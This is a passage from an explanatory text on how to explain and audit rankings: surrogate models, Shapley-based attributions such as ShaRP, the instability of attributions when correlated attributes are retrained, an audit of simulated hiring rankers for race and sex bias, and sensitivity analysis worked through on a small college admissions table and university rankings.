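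This is a poor way to choose a university. By the student's own reading of the data, Vanderbilt did better on two of the student's three priorities, the student–staff ratio and the percentage of women. The explainers measure how much an attribute matters to a university's rank, not how good the university is. The student could also have avoided the conflicting explanations by reading the surrogate's weights directly, since it is a weighted sum. A weighted sum has no hidden complexity that could cause the conflict, so it must come from how LIME and ICE sample and scale the data.

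### Testing the New Jersey explanation

The official in the state finance example blamed New Jersey's 12-place fall between 2006 and 2008 on its current assets, which fell by about 14 percent, and its ratio of tax to income, which rose from 0.06 to 0.07. A measure of the state's unfunded pension liabilities rose by half over the same period. The official had picked out this measure as one of the three most important attributes in MART's explanation, but left it out of the conclusion, apparently because LambdaMART gave it little importance for New Jersey.

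LambdaMART may not be reliable here. The official chose MART and LambdaMART as the two best surrogates from the 2006 deviation plot, but LambdaMART came fifth out of six on the states by both overall measures. Those measures cover only the top ten, so LambdaMART may still fit well around 40th place. The official would need to check the fit there in all three years before preferring LambdaMART's account of the pension liabilities.

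The official can test this explanation more directly by querying the surrogates, even though the real ranker is out of reach. They could put New Jersey's 2006 assets back into the 2008 table, rerun each well-fitting surrogate, and count how many of the 12 lost places the state regains. They could then do the same for the tax ratio and the pension liabilities, and restore the other 49 states' 2006 figures to see how much of the fall was due to those states' progress. If restoring the assets recovered most of the lost places in every surrogate, the official's explanation would be much stronger. It would still not be proven, because assets may be a proxy for another attribute that worsened at the same time.

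### Learning from a user's own ordering

*Podium* (Wall, Das and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar method to rebuild a ranking that exists only in the user's head. People often know that they prefer one car to another but can't say how much weight they give to price or fuel economy. The user drags a few rows of a table into their preferred order, and the program works out weights that fit this order and uses them to rank the whole table.

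The algorithm is Ranking SVM. For each pair of rows that the user has placed, the program subtracts one row's attributes from the other's and labels the result according to which row the user prefers. It then searches for weights that give the preferred row the higher score in as many pairs as possible. If no weights satisfy every pair, the program allows some violations but keeps them small, so the user always gets a result. The program needs at least five rows. If the user has placed fewer, it adds neighbouring rows, assuming that the user agrees with their order.

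In one example, a football fan puts five of 128 college teams in order. The resulting formula keeps that order, ranking the five teams 5th, 50th, 56th, 96th and 125th. It gives average rushing yards a weight of −1 percent, although more rushing yards should help a team. When the fan tells the program to emphasise that attribute, its weight rises to 7 percent. *RankAxis* (2022) later adopted the same way of deriving weights from dragged rows.

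Podium differs from TRIVEA mainly in that its users can correct the model. They can judge whether the weights seem right and move another row to adjust them, while an outsider studying a university ranking can't ask the publisher whether a surrogate is accurate. But Podium users don't always know how to interpret weights they didn't expect. When four visualisation experts used it to rank films, one decided that the weights reflected a subconscious preference for newer films, while another suspected that the model was wrong.

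Wall and colleagues also suggest using Podium to analyse an existing ranking. A second fan enters the final 2014 standings of each college football conference and compares the weights Podium infers. Points scored receives 26 percent of the weight in the Atlantic Coast Conference, far more than in any other, and the fan concludes that success there depends on offence.

The data can't support that conclusion. The formula has 12 weights, and that conference has only 14 teams. With 12 weights, a formula can reproduce any order of five teams, unless their statistics are linearly related, and most orders of 14. The weights would have looked just as meaningful if the fan had shuffled the standings. The state rankings have the same problem, with 50 states and 33 attributes in a single year, which is a good reason to train on several years at once.

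### When a surrogate is right for the wrong reasons

The main objection to surrogates is that one can match the published list for different reasons, and more data would not remove this objection. For the college's ranking, even a surrogate that ranks by essay alone puts the first five candidates in the right order, so it scores perfectly on Precision@4 and NDCG@4 and first deviates at sixth place. But if Bob's GPA fell from 4 to 2, the college's formula would drop him to sixth, while the surrogate would keep him first.

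Chen and colleagues applied their program, RankHow, to the vote for the National Basketball Association's most valuable player. RankHow searches for the weighted sum whose ranking differs from the published one by the fewest total places. One formula reproduced the journalists' top three exactly, with weights of 0.84 for blocks, 0.14 for assists, 0.02 for rebounds and zero for points scored. This seemed unrealistic, so they required a weight of at least 0.1 for points. The program then found a second formula that reproduced the top three, with the weight for blocks reduced to 0.49. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a formula found this way may not be the true explanation.

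The analyst can use RankHow's limits on weights to test whether the list shows that an attribute matters, by setting that attribute's weight to zero and searching again. If the fit hardly gets worse, the list is no evidence that the publisher uses the attribute. The analyst can also fit the formula to one part of the list, such as places 30 to 50.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of attributes by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the attributes are collinear, meaning that they carry much the same information. A ranking is faithful if it reflects the model it describes, stable if retraining the model leaves it unchanged, and complete if it puts every pair of attributes in order. They checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

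If two attributes are interchangeable, some training runs will produce a model that relies more on the first, and others will produce an equally good model that relies more on the second. A faithful and complete ranking of the attributes has to put the first ahead in one case and the second ahead in the other, so it isn't stable.

MART and LambdaMART are especially prone to this because they add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Once an early tree has used one attribute, a closely correlated attribute has little left to add. In Caraker and colleagues' idealised model, the first attribute appears 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as the second, where ρ is the correlation between them, or about five times as important when ρ is 0.9. They found unstable attributions in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

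### What several surrogates can and cannot settle

One reply to the objection is to train several surrogates and trust only what they agree on. There is good evidence for this from Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*. They generated 81 datasets from known formulas, trained models on each, and compared the models' explanations with the truth. An analyst with a published list is in much the same position, except that the true formula stays hidden. (Their models predicted categories, not ranks.)

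On average, the explanations were quite accurate, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well. In one dataset, ten models had test accuracies within three percentage points, yet the most important attribute in one model ranked 11th out of 20 in another. Correlation between attributes was the main cause of errors.

Across the datasets, the more the ten models agreed about which attributes mattered, the more accurate their explanations were, with correlations of 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. Agreement between the models' predictions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of their explanations (0.09 for SHAP and 0.02 for LIME). Similar explanations from TRIVEA's surrogates are therefore a much better sign of accuracy than similar lists. Agreement between explanations was a weaker guide to whether an attribute helps or hurts, with correlations of 0.33 for SHAP and 0.22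 for LIME.

*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) suggests measuring this agreement by applying NDCG to the two models' lists of attributes. The score depends on which model the analyst treats as correct, so with two surrogates it makes sense to calculate it both ways.

Averaging the explanations is less effective than checking whether they agree, and it brought only modest improvements in Wang and colleagues' tests. Caraker and colleagues found that averaging across at least 25 retrained models made the order of importance almost completely stable, but left interchangeable attributes tied. A tie is the right answer for someone studying a hidden ranker, because they can't tell from the lists which of the two attributes the publisher uses.

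Another reply is to hold back a year, train on the others, and see whether the surrogate predicts the missing list. Any serious attempt should include this test, because it catches surrogates that have only memorised the training lists. But it can't show which reasons are right. The models that disagreed widely in Wang and colleagues' study all did well on unseen data. A held-out year is most informative when its items break the old pattern. For example, the essay-only surrogate would fail if the applicants' GPA and SAT marks no longer added up to nine.

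A surrogate can also fit well overall but fail where it matters most. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found that surrogates could closely match a neural network's predictions but miss what made the network better than simpler models. Several predicted the real outcomes less well than a linear formula trained directly on the data. Similarly, a surrogate can place most universities correctly but misplace the few that the publisher's formula treats unusually, which may be the ones an analyst is asking about.

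This is a reason to check the fit locally, and recent work on language models gives another. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when an open model can explain a closed one. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, and deleted one sentence at a time to see how much each affected the answer. For the typical pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72 between their answers (measured by how strongly each model leaned towards yes) but only 0.45 between the effects of the deletions. When they deleted single words instead, the squared correlation between the effects was 0.17.

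These models had not been trained to imitate one another, so a purpose-built surrogate might do better. Part of the gap came from pooling all the questions. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the figures were 0.50 and 0.43. The models' answers had seemed so similar largely because every model could tell the yes questions from the no questions. Similarly, a surrogate that separates famous universities from obscure ones will match the whole list quite well, even if its order for places 51 to 100 is close to random.

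Chlenski and colleagues advise testing a surrogate on the kind of claim it is meant to support. For a claim about what moves a university up or down, that means comparing how the surrogate and the ranker respond to the same changes, which is difficult when outsiders can't query the ranker. The yearly lists may contain a few natural tests. If one university's research income jumped while its other attributes and closest competitors hardly changed, the analyst can check whether each surrogate predicts the change in rank that followed.

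None of these checks can reveal an attribute that is missing from the table. If a publisher uses a reputation survey but doesn't publish the results, every surrogate will assign the survey's influence to attributes that correlate with reputation, such as research income. The surrogates may still agree with one another, fit the held-out year and do well in every part of the list. The best clue would be a few universities that all the surrogates misplace in the same direction every year.

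## Attributing a position to an item's attributes

An analyst who can query a ranker, or who has its formula, can attribute an item's position to its attributes directly, without a surrogate. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which is the average change in the outcome when an attribute's value is revealed, taken over all orders of revealing the item's attribute values. Methods differ in which outcome they measure and in what they substitute for the values still hidden, and either choice can change which attribute seems to matter most.

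### The Shapley formula for a weighted sum

With n attributes, the Shapley value of attribute i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of attributes that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of attributes in S. The value function v(S) is the expected outcome when only the attributes in S are known. The first bracket is the fraction of all attribute orders in which exactly the attributes in S come before i. With three attributes, this weight is 1/3 when i comes first or last, and 1/6 for each of the two sets S that put i second.

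*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) lists the four conditions that only this formula satisfies. The shares add up to the whole outcome (efficiency), an attribute that never changes v gets nothing (dummy), two attributes that always change v equally get equal shares (symmetry), and the shares for the sum of two outcomes equal the sums of the shares for each outcome (additivity). All four conditions take v as given, so they do not help an analyst choose it.

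For a weighted sum, an attribute changes the score by the same amount whichever other attribute values are known, so the formula simplifies to weight × (value − mean). *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves this for independent attributes. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) points out that it also holds for correlated attributes if the analyst fills in the hidden values without regard to the known ones.

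Kat ranks sixth in the college's table, with a GPA of 5, an SAT score of 4 and an essay score of 2. The averages are 4.25, 4.25 and 3.5.

- GPA: 0.4 × (5 − 4.25) = +0.30
- SAT: 0.4 × (4 − 4.25) = −0.10
- Essay: 0.2 × (2 − 3.5) = −0.30

These add up to −0.10, the difference between Kat's score of 4.0 and the average of 4.1. The strong GPA and the weak essay cancel exactly. But Kat probably wants to know why there was no interview, and the difference from the average score doesn't explain that.

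### Two ways to rescale the contributions

Yuan and Dasgupta object that this calculation compares Kat with an imaginary candidate who has the average mark in everything, and that it explains a score, which means little in a ranking except in relation to other scores. For rankers that use a weighted sum, they propose two alternative calculations.

The first divides each weighted mark by the sum of everyone's scores, which is 32.8 for the college. Kat's GPA contributes 0.4 × 5 / 32.8 = 0.061, the SAT 0.049 and the essay 0.012, which add up to Kat's 12.2 percent of all the points. Because the divisor includes every candidate, a change to anyone's marks changes everyone's contributions. Counting the full weighted mark in effect compares Kat with an imaginary candidate who has zero in everything, instead of the equally imaginary average candidate. Kat's essay therefore now makes a positive contribution,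 even though it is the worst of the eight.

The result also depends on where each scale starts. Yuan and Dasgupta first rescale every attribute to run from 0 to 1. If the college did so, using the lowest and highest marks in the table, the order of candidates would stay the same but Kat's contributions would become 0.083, 0.042 and 0. Moving the zero point does not change weight × (value − mean), because the value and the mean shift by the same amount.

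Their second replacement explains a candidate's relevance, (1 − rank / lowest rank)^p, by dividing it among the attributes in proportion to the candidate's weighted marks. The user chooses the exponent p, which sets how quickly relevance decreases down the list. With p = 1, Kat's relevance is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25, of which the GPA accounts for 0.125, the SAT for 0.100 and the essay for 0.025. Larger exponents suit search engines or university rankings, where the first few places get most of the attention.

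This makes the total depend on rank, but the split between attributes is still 50, 40 and 10 percent, as in the first version. Neither version can show that one attribute matters more to Kat's rank than to Kat's score. Osi is in last place and therefore has zero relevance, so all of Osi's contributions are zero whatever the marks. Bob and Cal have identical marks, but with p = 20 Bob's contributions are about 22 times as large as Cal's, because the rule for ties puts Bob first.

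Yuan and Dasgupta use p = 20 in a simulated example with an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, and the disadvantaged group's contributions come out close to zero. An exponent that high would give near-zero contributions for almost anyone outside the top places, because an item a quarter of the way down the list has a relevance of only 0.003.

### ShaRP and explanations of rank

Pliatsika and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but change the outcome it is applied to. Their method, ShaRP, can explain an item's score, its rank, its presence in the top-k, or its order relative to one other item. It needs only query access to the ranker, so it works for learned rankers as well as scoring formulas.

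To explain Kat's rank, the program keeps some of Kat's marks and takes the rest from another candidate. It puts this hybrid in Kat's place, ranks the list again and records the hybrid's position. Then it replaces one more of Kat's marks and repeats the ranking. For example, Kat's GPA with Bob's SAT and essay marks gives 5, 5 and 5, which comes first. Replacing the GPA with Bob's 4 drops the hybrid to third, behind Bob and Cal, so in this step Kat's GPA raises the hybrid by two places. The program averages these changes in position over all the other candidates and all the sets of marks, using the weights in the Shapley formula.

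The table is small enough to work through by hand. Here the hybrid keeps Kat's row, and the earlier row wins ties. The score figures differ slightly from those above because ShaRP compares Kat with only the other seven candidates.

| Outcome | Average with another candidate's marks | GPA | SAT | Essay | Kat's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4.11 | +0.34 | −0.11 | −0.34 | 4.00 |
| Rank (in places gained) | 5.00 | +0.98 | −0.74 | −1.24 | 6 |
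| Place in the top four | 0.43 | +0.17 | −0.26 | −0.33 | 0 |

The essay lowers Kat's rank by more places than the GPA raises it, although their effects on the score cancel out. The SAT's contribution changes most. It has little effect on the score, but it reduces Kat's chance of an interview more than the GPA increases it. Kat ranks just below a cluster of candidates and would have passed two of them with an SAT mark of 5.

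The same thing happens in the two charts for Texas A&M described earlier, where three of the six pairs of research areas swap order between score and rank. In the rank explanation, systems research accounts for 20.78 places, AI for 19.52, interdisciplinary research for 18.71 and theory for 1.95. Together, these 60.96 places move the department up from the middle of the list (94.5) to 33.54, about half a place from its actual rank of 34.

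The two explanations differ partly because a few very high scores raise the average score but not the average rank. More than 70 percent of the departments score below the mean, so a department well within the upper half of the list can have mostly negative contributions to its score.

Pliatsika and colleagues also tested artificial lists in which they controlled how the attributes varied. With a fixed formula, the attribute that varied more tended to dominate at the top, but either could dominate in the middle. An attribute with only two values split the list into two blocks, and the other attribute set the order within each. Changing one item's values sometimes lifted it from the middle of the list into the top tenth. This is evidence against explaining an item only by comparing it with its neighbours, an approach that assumes ranks change only locally.

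### Why one item ranks above another

To explain how one item ranks relative to another, ShaRP substitutes values only from that other item. Georgia Tech, in fifth place, trails sixth-placed Stanford in AI, theory and interdisciplinary research but leads in systems, with an adjusted publication count of 7.8 to Stanford's 5.4. Systems improves Georgia Tech's rank by five places relative to Stanford, which outweighs the other three areas. Michigan, in seventh place, has a higher systems count of 9.0 but still ranks below Stanford.

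Pliatsika and colleagues say that the contributions add up to half the difference between the two ranks, which holds if the starting point is the pair's average. Their published algorithm starts from the other item, so its steps should add up to the full difference, apart from the effect of ties. Anyone reporting pairwise figures should check which starting point the software uses.

*Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022) deals with a harder case, in which people's choices between pairs do not fit any single ranking, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If every item has a consistent score, an analyst can explain a preference by subtracting one item's Shapley values from the other's. The paper argues that real preferences are seldom so consistent, and its method, PrefSHAP, explains the preference between two items directly.

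### Attributing a ranking to its weights

A college revising its ranking formula may want to know how much each weight contributed to the result. Standke and colleagues answer this with the Shapley formula, treating the weights as the players. The analyst specifies which other weights the college might have chosen and how likely each was, and these alternatives stand in for the weights still hidden. The outcome can be the number of pairs that swap order, the largest change in any item's rank, a change in who makes the top-k, or the effect on one item.

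Whether the essay's low weight helps Kat depends heavily on the alternative. It helps compared with ranking by the essay alone, which would put Kat last. If all three marks were weighted equally instead, Kat would stay sixth.

Standke and colleagues also prove that, with a weighted sum and many attributes, computing the exact effect on top-k membership belongs to a class of counting problems with no known efficient method. Exact computation is still feasible when the number of attributes is fixed, and random sampling gives a good approximation in every case they consider.

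### Fidelity and running time

Pliatsika and colleagues measure fidelity by adding an explanation's contributions to the average outcome and comparing the total with the actual outcome. A perfect match gives 1. ShaRP's average fidelity was 1.00 for both score and rank. For explanations of scores, the average was 0.97 to 1.00 for SHAP and 0.94 to 0.98 for LIME, depending on the dataset. Yuan and Dasgupta's first method, which Pliatsika and colleagues adapted for the comparison, reached 0.85 on the computer science departments and between 0.14 and 0.64 on the other datasets.

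High fidelity is weak evidence that an explanation is right, because Shapley values add up to the outcome by construction. An explanation that attributed the entire shortfall of 0.10 points to Kat's SAT mark, and none to the other marks, would also have a fidelity of 1. The low figures also need care, because Yuan and Dasgupta's contributions add up exactly to a candidate's share of all the points, so at least part of their poor result must come from converting that share into a score.

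A second test measured whether similar items get similar explanations. On the department ranking, SHAP gave nearly identical explanations to departments with similar attributes even when their ranks were far apart. LIME reflected both attributes and rank to some extent, but only ShaRP's rank explanations and Yuan and Dasgupta's relevance method did so consistently. DEXER, an earlier tool that fits a linear model to the ranks and then applies SHAP, behaved much like the methods that explain scores. These results are a fair reason to use a rank-based method for questions about rank, though the test favours such methods because it counts distance in rank.

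The time needed for exact computation grows in proportion to the number of items and roughly doubles with each added attribute. Explaining one university's rank took 0.42 seconds in a list of 1,397 with five attributes. When a learned model ranked 3,546 people in Alaska with ten attributes by predicted income, each explanation took 1,956 seconds. Explaining all of their ranks one after another would take about 80 days.

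Two shortcuts cut this to 9.45 seconds per person, or about nine hours for everyone. The program takes values from 20 randomly chosen people instead of all of them, and it stores and reuses the model's earlier outputs. Fidelity was still 0.994. Also replacing at most two attributes at a time cut the time to 2.05 seconds per person, but fidelity fell to 0.83. Since fidelity measures only the total, an analyst who uses these shortcuts should also run the program with several random samples to see whether the individual contributions change.

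### Auditing two hiring rankers for race and sex

Pliatsika and colleagues used ShaRP to audit two learned rankers on simulated data about applicants to a moving company. The data include each applicant's sex, race and weight-lifting ability, and are deliberately biased. For example, Black applicants have lower qualification scores than white applicants of similar ability. One ranker was built with XGBoost and the other with LightGBM, both of which build many small decision trees. The researchers explained the ranks of 100 of the 2,000 test applicants, ten from each tenth of the list.

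The XGBoost ranker did not appear to use sex, but race raised applicants by around 400 places through much of the list. Weight-lifting ability had an erratic effect, lowering applicants between the 60th and 70th percentiles and raising them between the 70th and 80th. The LightGBM ranker relied heavily on both sex and race. In several parts of the list, weight-lifting, the one attribute with an obvious connection to the job, made almost no difference.

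Pliatsika and colleagues then trained both rankers on data that an earlier fairness method had corrected. Weight-lifting became more important in the LightGBM ranker, but race and sex still sometimes outweighed it. The researchers conclude that the correction worked only in the top tenth of the list. Checking only the top candidates would have missed its failure further down.

The audit's attributions for real census data differed between two populations. In the Alaskan income ranking, hours worked, marital status, age and race had the most influence overall, and education mattered only in the top fifth. In a ranking of 135,924 people in Texas, education was among the most important attributes and race had limited influence. The results come from separate models as well as separate populations, so the difference could be due to either or both.

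The finding that the XGBoost ranker did not use sex applies only to direct use, because ShaRP changes an applicant's recorded sex while leaving some of the other attributes alone. Women tend to have lower weight-lifting results in the original data, so a ranker could place them lower through that attribute even if sex received no credit. An auditor who wants to know how women fare also needs the group comparisons described earlier.

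### Choosing the comparison

Every attribution compares an item with something, and changing the comparison can reverse the sign of an attribute's contribution. The table below applies weight × (Kat's mark − comparison mark) to the same three marks.

| Kat compared with | GPA | SAT | Essay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate with zero in everything | +2.00 | +1.60 | +0.40 | +4.00 |
| The average of all eight | +0.30 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
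| The average of the four interviewed | +0.30 | −0.30 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Dia | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

The arithmetic in each row is correct, but only the last two rows are closely relevant to why Kat missed an interview. The first row is hard to justify for a college whose lowest recorded mark is 2.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such choices in credit, health and fraud detection, using the same models and display throughout. No choice did best on every technical measure. Comparing with zero gave attributions that agreed poorly with those drawn from the data, and the 37 people who reviewed cases tended to find them confusing. With zero, the reviewers' odds of calling an explanation clear were 43 percent below the average, while the odds were 52 percent above it when the program drew each hidden value separately from the data.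 None of the eight choices made the reviewers more accurate. The results come from yes-or-no decisions about single cases and may not carry over to rankings, but they do give a reason to distrust software that compares with zero by default.

### Correlated attributes

The calculations so far use the marginal, or interventional, approach, which fills in hidden marks without regard to the known ones. The conditional, or observational, approach draws the hidden marks only from items that match on the known ones. The two approaches agree when attributes are independent. When attributes are dependent, learning one changes what to expect of the others, and this alters how much credit each receives, as *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) explains.

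In the college's table, three candidates have a GPA of 5, and all three have an SAT mark of 4. Under the marginal approach, learning Kat's GPA raises the expected score from 4.1 to 4.4. Under the conditional approach, it rises only to 4.2, the average score of those three, because a GPA of 5 in this table also implies a middling SAT mark. The full calculation gives conditional values of +0.05 for the GPA, 0 for the SAT and −0.15 for the essay, compared with marginal values of +0.30, −0.10 and −0.30. Both sets add up to −0.10.

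The conditional approach can also give credit to an attribute that the ranker never uses. Rozenfeld derives the values for a weighted sum of two attributes, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With weights β₁ and β₂, values x₁ and x₂, and a correlation of ρ, the first attribute receives β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂). If β₁ is 0, the ranker ignores the first attribute, but that attribute still receives (ρ/2)β₂x₁. For example, when ρ is 0.8 and β₂, x₁ and x₂ are all 1, it receives 0.4 of the total of 1.

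The marginal approach has a different flaw, which is that it can create items that could not exist, such as Rozenfeld's example of a child under 16 with a driving licence. None of the college's candidates has a 5 in both GPA and SAT, yet hybrids that do account for part of the 0.98 places attributed to Kat's GPA. A weighted sum will score such a hybrid correctly, but a learned ranker's training data may have contained nothing like it, so its output may be close to arbitrary.

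Rozenfeld argues that analysts should always prefer the marginal approach. Replacing one input while keeping the others fixed shows how the model uses it, and the model's poor behaviour on strange inputs is a practical problem that better data or models may reduce. For two attributes, the conditional values equal the average of two causal explanations, one in which the first attribute drives the second and one in which the reverse holds, but the data don't establish that either is true.

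Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values should depend on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on LendingClub loans, then replaced up to ten of each applicant's attributes with their averages, starting with the one that the explanation ranked highest. Following the marginal values lowered the predicted risk much more than following the conditional ones. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. In this case, ranking genes by conditional values identified more of the true genes, because those values shared credit among correlated genes when the model had picked only one.

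The loan result follows partly from how marginal values are defined, because for a model based on a weighted sum, the marginal value measures exactly how much the prediction changes when an attribute moves to its average. Still, the distinction between marginal and conditional values is sound and applies directly to rankings. A rejected applicant who asks what the ranker did with a recorded attribute needs the marginal values. Conditional values can help an auditor look for stand-ins for race or sex, because they can assign credit to a protected attribute that the designers removed from the model. That credit reflects correlation, so it is only grounds for suspicion. Chen and colleagues note that a plain correlation analysis can also find such stand-ins.

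The conditional approach is also harder to carry out. Kat is the only candidate with an essay mark of 2, so conditioning on the essay leaves no other candidates to estimate from. The same problem arises in larger datasets when an analyst conditions on several attributes at once, and the program then has to estimate the missing distribution with another model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every report of Shapley values name the approach used, which would at least let readers see when two explanations disagree because their approaches differ.

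### Attributions that change with retraining

The proof by Caraker and colleagues discussed above also applies to learned rankers. In lending, for example, income and the debt-to-income ratio are often strongly correlated. Caraker and colleagues write that over 20 retrainings with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income as the main driver about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons, so the stated reason could depend on a random seed.

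They draw the same conclusion about audits for indirect discrimination. If a protected attribute and a legitimate one are strongly correlated, chance can determine which one SHAP attributes the outcome to. The moving-company audit could have this problem because it compares a single XGBoost ranker with a single LightGBM ranker on each version of the data, so some of the apparent difference between the two programs could come from variation between training runs. Switching to conditional values does not always help, because the proof still applies when the correlated attributes have equal causal effects.

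*RoSHAP* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single run can be badly misleading. The researchers simulated 600 cases with 1,000 attributes, only ten of which carried any information, and trained an XGBoost classifier. SHAP values from one run gave four of the ten an importance of zero or almost zero, including the strongest, which ranked 669th. The researchers then resampled the data and retrained the model 1,000 times, scoring each attribute by how often it had any effect, how large the effect was and how little it varied. This put eight of the ten in the top 12, with the strongest in first place. Ten retrainings also put eight in the top 12, so a useful check need not take much computation.

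This simulation is harder than most rankings of applicants or borrowers because it has so few cases per attribute. A dataset with five well-measured attributes should give steadier results, unless two of them are nearly interchangeable. Caraker and colleagues suggest training at least five models and testing, for each pair of attributes, whether the average difference in importance is large compared with its variation between models. If it isn't, the analyst should report a tie.

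Averaging across models shows what the training procedure tends to produce, which helps an auditor decide whether the procedure is sound or a designer decide which data to collect. A rejected applicant, however, needs an explanation of the particular ranker that made the decision, and ideally some indication of how much chance was involved. That explanation can be accurate even if a retrained version of the ranker would have worked differently.

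### Why an attribution is poor advice on how to rise

Pliatsika and colleagues write that Texas A&M should focus on interdisciplinary research and AI to improve its score, and on systems to improve its rank, but their attributions don't support this advice. A large positive contribution means that the department's current strength in an area already raises its score or rank above what typical values would give. The benefit of further growth depends on the formula and on how far ahead the next departments are.

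Kat's case illustrates the difference. The GPA makes the largest positive contribution to Kat's score, but it already equals the highest mark in the table. The essay makes the most negative contribution, but Kat would need two more essay marks to reach fourth place and an interview. One more would bring Kat level with Eli and Fay and, under the rule for ties, leave Kat sixth. A single extra SAT mark would be enough to reach fourth, although the SAT's contribution of −0.10 is the smallest of the three. The SAT has twice the essay's weight, and Kat's SAT mark is low only compared with those of the candidates just above.

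Even that calculation assumes that Kat can raise one mark without affecting the others and that nobody else improves. It also leaves out effort, since one SAT point may take far longer to gain than two essay points. An analyst advising Kat should therefore start from the changes Kat could realistically make, submit each one to the ranker and read off the new rank.

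## Varying the formula and the pool

Predicting Kat's new rank by submitting her improved marks assumes that the college keeps its formula and that the same seven others apply, but either could change. Sensitivity analysis varies a ranker's inputs or settings in a planned way and measures how the ranking changes. Analysts call anything they vary a factor.

### What analysts vary

| Factor | What the analyst does | What a changed order would mean |
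|---|---|---|
| Weights | Moves weight between attributes, or draws weights at random | The order depends on a judgement about importance |
| Form of the formula | Replaces the weighted average with, say, a geometric mean | The order depends on how far strengths can make up for weaknesses |
| Scaling | Uses raw marks, or rescales them to run from 0 to 1 | Units or outliers affect how much each attribute counts |
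| Attributes included | Leaves out one attribute at a time | A single measure carries the result |
| Missing data | Drops incomplete items, or fills the gaps in different ways | Some places rest on guesses |
| Tie-breaking | Reverses or randomises the order of tied items | A place depends on an arbitrary rule |
| Training | Retrains a learned ranker with new random seeds or resampled examples | Chance in training affects the order |
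| Size and make-up of the pool | Adds, removes or redraws items | An item's place depends on who else is in the list |
| Group means and correlations | Simulates groups with different typical marks | Group differences in the data carry over into the ranking |
| Rank range | Compares the top ten with, say, places 30 to 60 | A finding holds in only one part of the list |

Some choices that look technical, such as how to rescale an attribute, can decide which university comes first. *How Reliable are University Rankings?* ranks 609 American universities on eleven attributes, ten of which are percentages or ratios that need no rescaling. The eleventh compares what a university spends on each student with what the student pays, and the paper rescales it to run from 0 to 1. Caltech has the highest value, so it gets 1.0, while Harvard gets 0.5. The faculty-to-student ratio has the same 9 percent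 weight, but it is 0.1 or 0.2 for every university in the top twenty, so it hardly separates them. On the paper's rounded figures, the rescaled attribute accounts for all of Caltech's lead over Harvard.

Missing data can remove an item from a ranking altogether. If the paper had kept only universities with complete records, Stanford and most University of California campuses would have disappeared from the list. The Global Innovation Index, which ranks economies, instead leaves gaps unfilled and averages the indicators each economy has. Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* that this has the same effect as filling each gap with the average of the economy's other indicators in that category.

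### Sweeping the essay weight

The simplest test is to vary one weight across its whole range. Let w be the essay's weight in the college's formula, with the remaining weight split equally between the GPA and the SAT.

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Bob, Cal | 4.5 + 0.5w |
| Dia | 4.5 − 0.5w |
| Eli, Fay | 4.5 − 1.5w |
| Kat | 4.5 − 2.5w |
| Leo | 4 − w |
| Osi | 3 |

The first three are the same for any w above 0. Kat's score falls fastest as w rises, dropping below Leo's when w passes 1/3 and below Osi's when w passes 0.6. The list therefore has three possible orders, which differ only in the last three places. The college interviews the same four people whatever weight it gives the essay.

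The interview list is less secure than this suggests, because Eli and Fay are tied at every value of w and the tie-breaking rule always decides who gets the fourth interview. As the LineUp example showed, moving just 0.01 of weight from the SAT to the GPA gives it to Fay. The sweep doesn't show this because it always keeps the GPA and SAT weights equal.

If all three weights vary and every set of non-negative weights adding up to 1 is equally likely, Bob and Dia always get an interview and Cal gets one seven times in eight. Eli and Fay each get an interview half the time. Kat gets an interview an eighth of the time, when the GPA's weight exceeds the essay's by more than 0.5. Leo and Osi never do.

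### One factor at a time, or several together

Varying one factor at a time is easy to do and explain, but it can miss interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another. Suppose a ninth applicant to the college has a GPA of 3, an SAT mark of 2 and an essay mark of 3, and comes last. The college also considers rescaling each attribute so that the lowest mark in the pool becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, while keeping the weights at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

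| | Eight applicants | Nine applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Raw marks | Eli gets the fourth interview | Eli gets the fourth interview |
| Marks rescaled from 0 to 1 | Eli gets the fourth interview | Fay gets the fourth interview |

Neither change alone affects who gets an interview. Together they replace Eli with Fay, because the newcomer's low SAT mark stretches the SAT scale. One SAT mark then covers a third of its scale, while one GPA mark still covers half. This helps Fay, who has a higher GPA than Eli but a lower SAT mark.

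In the university data, the University of California at Los Angeles (UCLA) similarly falls further when both the weights and the formula change. It ranks 17th under the paper's own weights and a weighted average. Equal weights lower it four places to 21st. Keeping the original weights but using a geometric mean, which multiplies the attributes together and so lowers the score sharply when a value is very low, drops it eight places to 25th. Making both changes drops it 19 places to 36th, more than the 12 places that the separate losses add up to. This is probably because few of UCLA's alumni donate. Equal weighting roughly doubles the weight of that attribute, and the geometric mean increases the effect of a low value.

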